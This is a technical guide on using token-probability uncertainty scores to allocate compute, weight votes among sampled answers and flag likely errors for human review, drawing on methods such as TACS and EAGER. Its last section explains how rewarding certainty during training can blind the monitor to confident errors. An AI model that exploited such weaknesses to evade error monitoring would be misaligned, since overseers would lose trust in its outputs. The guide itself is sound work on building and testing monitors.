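An operator can use an uncertainty score to decide which questions to spend more computation on, which of several answers to return, or which answers a person should check. A score that works for one of these decisions may be useless for another, so it makes sense to settle on the decision before choosing a score.

### Match the signal to the decision

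A score used to give hard questions more computation must rank questions by difficulty, whereas one used to choose among answers must rank responses to the same question. Human review can use both kinds of ranking, because a reviewer wants to see likely errors whether the question was hard or this particular attempt went wrong. Pooled AUROC is therefore a fair measure for review, as long as the test questions resemble real traffic.

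Zhou and colleagues' averages over five models and three benchmarks show how much the choice of signal matters. The first results column gives the cross-question index, and the second gives the within-question AUROC.

| Signal | First 1,000 tokens, ranking questions | Last 1,000 tokens, ranking responses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap, first to twentieth token | 0.723 | 0.626 |
| Self-certainty, top 20 tokens | 0.717 | 0.626 |
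| Negative entropy, top 20 tokens | 0.708 | 0.589 |
| Maximum log probability | 0.709 | 0.585 |

Any of the four measures works for ranking questions early. Entropy ranks questions better over the first 1,000 tokens than over the whole response, where its index was 0.664. For choosing among answers, the logit gap and self-certainty are better defaults. With the logit gap, the last 100 tokens did about as well as the last 500 (0.639 and 0.638), so the late window can be short. The early window needs more text, since its index was only 0.578 after 100 tokens and reached 0.735 after 2,000.

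*EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to allocate computation within a response. It starts with one response and splits it in two whenever entropy passes a threshold, continuing from each of the two most likely tokens. The number of responses can range from one for an easy question to a preset maximum for a hard one. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, 61% of responses were right, compared with 62% for ordinary parallel sampling. Across the models and benchmarks tested, the method used up to 65% fewer tokens. The evidence for it is a correlation of −0.55 between a question's peak entropy and its share of right responses. Because that correlation compares different questions, it supports using entropy to allocate computation but not to choose among finished responses to the same question.

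### A worked case: TACS

Zhou and colleagues combine an early and a late score in a method called Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS):

1. The model writes responses to a question. A response qualifies if its mean logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens reaches a threshold set for that model.
2. Sampling stops when 32 responses have qualified, or at 256 responses in total.
3. The software ranks all responses with a valid answer by their mean logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The least certain of n responses gets a weight of 1 and the most certain a weight of n.
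4. The answer with the largest total weight wins.

Suppose three responses give the answer 12 and have ranks 1, 2 and 3, while two give 15 and have ranks 4 and 5. A majority vote returns 12, but the weighted vote returns 15, because the ranks for 15 sum to 9 and those for 12 sum to 6.

TACS reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, at 17.6% of the token cost. The two stages contributed differently:

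| Sampling | Token cost | Majority vote | Vote weighted by last 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 responses | 100% | 78.71% | 79.71% |
| Early allocation | 17.6% | 78.44% | 79.54% |
| 32 responses | 12.5% | 78.27% | Not reported |

Early allocation reduces token use but lowers accuracy by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Late voting raises accuracy by about one point without changing token use.

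Most of the token saving, though, comes from drawing fewer responses, which requires no monitor. A plain majority vote over 32 responses uses fewer tokens than early allocation and is 0.17 points less accurate. With the same number of tokens as early allocation, an operator could draw about 45 responses to every question. Interpolating between the published accuracies for 32 and 128 responses (78.63%) gives 78.3% to 78.4% for 45 responses, so directing the extra samples to uncertain questions seems to add about a tenth of a point. The most useful missing comparison is the late weighted vote with 32 or 45 responses per question.

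For some models and benchmarks, the early threshold had little or no effect. Both Qwen models' token use on both AIME sets was 12.5% or 12.6%, the same as for a fixed 32 responses, so nearly every response must have qualified. Across all three benchmarks, every model did generate more responses for its hardest third of questions than for its easiest third. But those groups mix mathematics with science, and science answers probably contain more ordinary words, which have smaller logit gaps regardless of difficulty.

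The gain from late voting depends on the model. With early allocation, it was 2.58 points for Gemma 4-E4B, 1.37 for Qwen3-8B, 1.07 for Qwen3-32B, 0.50 for GPT-OSS-20B and −0.01 for Gemma 4-26B-A4B, an average of 1.10. Weighting the votes by the whole response instead of its last 500 tokens still gave an average gain of 0.69 points, so the late window accounts for less than half of the improvement.

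The scored region matters more when the operator discards responses. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the most confident tenth of 256 responses, using Fu and colleagues' confidence score. Accuracy was 79.29% when they ranked responses by their final segment. It was 77.51% when they ranked them by their least confident windows, which was lower than with a plain majority vote.

All these results come from replaying stored responses. A live system that sampled one response at a time would be slow, and one that sampled in large batches would often overshoot the target of 32.

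### Set the threshold on the model that will run

Zhou and colleagues set each model's early threshold on BRUMO 2025, a mathematics competition outside their test benchmarks, and the thresholds ranged from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B. If an operator used Qwen3-8B's threshold for GPT-OSS-20B, almost no response would qualify, because even GPT-OSS-20B's digit tokens have an average gap of only 17.5. The software would then draw 256 responses to nearly every question, saving almost no computation.

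Sampling settings can also change the scale. Software applies a temperature T by dividing every logit by T, so a gap of 12 at temperature 1 becomes 20 at temperature 0.6. The ranking by logit gap stays the same, but a fixed threshold falls at a different point in that ranking. An operator should record whether the software reports probabilities before or after temperature is applied, and set the threshold again whenever the model version, prompt format or temperature changes.

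When a monitor decides how much computation to use, the operator can set its threshold according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from one finished chain, the probability that its answer is right. The software samples more chains only if that probability is below a threshold. For each benchmark, they tried a range of thresholds on validation questions and picked the one that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a point of the best.

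The method used 71.7% fewer tokens than sampling several chains for every question, and accuracy changed by −0.41 points (± 0.58). The network was trained on medical questions and transferred to three other benchmarks with only the threshold reset. Its inputs also include length and wording, so these results can't be attributed to token probabilities alone.

### How many alarms are real?

For human review, the right threshold also depends on how often the model is wrong. If π is the share of wrong answers, c the share of errors the monitor catches and f the share of right answers it flags by mistake, then:

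share of alarms that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of right answers. For 10,000 answers:

| | 2% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 120 | 1,800 |
| Right answers flagged | 980 | 700 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 11% | 72% |
| Errors missed | 80 | 1,200 |

The same monitor gives mostly false alarms on the more accurate model, but it may still be worth having. At the 2% error rate, there are 120 errors among the 1,100 flagged answers, while checking 1,100 answers at random would find about 22. At the 30% error rate, there are 1,800 errors among the 2,500 flagged answers, while checking the same number at random would find 750.

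At best, these signals catch about 60% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86 if scores for errors and non-errors are normally distributed with equal variance. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the logit gap's pooled AUROC was 0.866 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.684 for GPT-OSS-20B. Under the same assumption, the monitor would catch about 27% of GPT-OSS-20B's errors at that false-alarm rate.

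Measuring the catch rate takes a lot of labelled data when errors are rare. To estimate a rate of 60% to within 10 points either way, an operator needs about 92 wrong answers. That means labelling about 4,600 answers if 2% are wrong, or about 300 if 30% are.

### Test within questions and against length

Even a monitor meant only for review should be tested within questions, because the result shows whether the score adds information beyond question difficulty. The score's direction has to be the same for all questions.

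The second test is against a baseline that knows only the number of tokens in the response.

Thoria and colleagues tested skipping repeated sampling on the most confident 30% of questions for Gemma 4 31B. This missed none of 20 failures when they removed the text after the final answer, but seven when they left it in. They attribute the misses to response length leaking into the uncertainty features.

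### Add repeated sampling where it pays

Agreement among samples usually detects errors better than token scores, but each extra sample takes more compute. A system can save some of that compute by drawing only one response when confidence is high. If it normally draws 15 responses per question but accepts the first response for the 30% of questions with the highest confidence, it needs an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 15 = 10.8 responses per question, which is 28% fewer.

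The share that can safely be skipped is uncertain, because missing none of 20 failures is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. An operator would want to test on many more failures before relying on the 30% figure.

Repeated sampling doesn't expose confident errors that recur across samples, as happens when a model has committed to a wrong approach. Suppose 95% of a model's chains lead to the same wrong answer. All 15 samples will agree 46% of the time, and the wrong answer will almost always win a majority vote. If each chain also ends with high certainty, the token scores won't flag the error either. Catching it requires evidence from outside the model, such as running the code, redoing the calculation in software, or asking a person or a different model. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers would show how common such errors are.

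### What each kind of reasoning leaves to read

The procedure is the same for every architecture, but the available signals and the most important checks differ:

| Reasoning | What a monitor can read | Check before use | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Logit gap or entropy at every token | Does the score separate responses to the same question, and does it beat length? | Log-probabilities for the reasoning and the answer |
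| Compressed | The same signals over fewer tokens | Does the old threshold still give the same false-alarm rate? Does the score cover calculations that moved into the visible answer? | Same as for written reasoning |
| Soft-token | Entropy and gaps at each mixing step; answer tokens | Are wrong answers more or less uncertain than right ones, once runs that got stuck are excluded? | Control of the decoding software |
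| Continuous-thought | Answer-token probabilities; hidden states, through a probe or the logit lens | Does the answer change when noise replaces the hidden steps? Does the readout predict errors on new questions? | Answer log-probabilities, or the model's weights for hidden states |
| Looped | Probabilities after the last loop; changes between loops | Do changes between loops add anything to the last loop's probabilities, or do they only show that the answer has settled? | The model's weights for earlier loops |

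Token signals have had large within-question tests only on written reasoning. For the other four kinds of model, operators should treat the signals as unproven and expect to run the tests themselves.

Operators who have the weights and labelled examples can use a probe on hidden states with any of these kinds of model. Ordinary probes, however, have been no better than counting answers at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to the same question.

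### What commercial interfaces expose

Some interfaces return only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, as GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did when Thoria and colleagues tested them. The logit gap between the first and twentieth tokens can still be calculated from those 20, but the entropy changes. In the earlier distribution, with one token at 0.6 and forty at 0.01, the full entropy is 2.15 nats, but the top 20 tokens contribute only 1.18. Software that rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, as EAGER does, would give 1.26. An operator can use any of these versions, as long as the threshold was set using the same one.

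Many newer interfaces return no token probabilities when the model reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so customers can't get token probabilities from them at all. Customers can get them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning turned off.

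Google offered log-probabilities and later withdrew them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that working requests had begun to fail that day. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and a reply on Google's forum described it as intended for all 3.x models.

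For Claude models, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

Partial access can also break a monitor. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. Some models returned the written token's log-probability but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. A monitor can compute negative log-likelihood from that one value, but not entropy or the gap between top tokens. A monitor that depends on a third-party API therefore needs a fallback in case log-probabilities become unavailable.

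Companies could restore most of the signal by releasing log-probabilities for the visible answer, without revealing the reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' data, scoring only the summary a model writes after its reasoning gave a within-question AUROC of 0.610 and a cross-question index of 0.741, almost the same as for the whole response (0.615 and 0.740). These log-probabilities might therefore be enough for review or for weighting votes, but they would arrive too late to stop a bad attempt early.

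An operator who can't get token probabilities can still sample repeatedly and compare the answers, or measure output length. Anthropic's interface reports the number of output tokens, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents an interface that returns the chain of thought as text. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own hardware avoid these limits.

### Keep the monitored signal out of the reward

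Developers sometimes reward certainty during training because it can raise accuracy, but this makes certainty weaker evidence that an answer is right. At a 30% error rate, the monitor from the base-rate example leaves 7,500 of 10,000 answers unflagged, and 1,200 of those are wrong. Rewarding every unflagged answer would reinforce those 1,200 errors along with the 6,300 right answers.

If training rewards one token-level signal, monitoring a different one offers little protection, because entropy, the logit gap and self-certainty are all computed from the same next-token distribution. Training that sharpens this distribution will usually move all three. Selecting model versions for their low alarm rates could have a similar but slower effect, even if the signal is never part of the reward.

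No published experiment seems to have measured how much worse a monitor detects errors when its own signal is used as the reward. Researchers could run a simple test by training two copies of a model, one with a correctness reward alone and one with a certainty bonus added, and comparing each signal's within-question AUROC between the two. Until then, a developer who wants both the accuracy gain and the monitor should reward correctness, use the monitored signal only for testing, and measure its AUROC again after every round of training.
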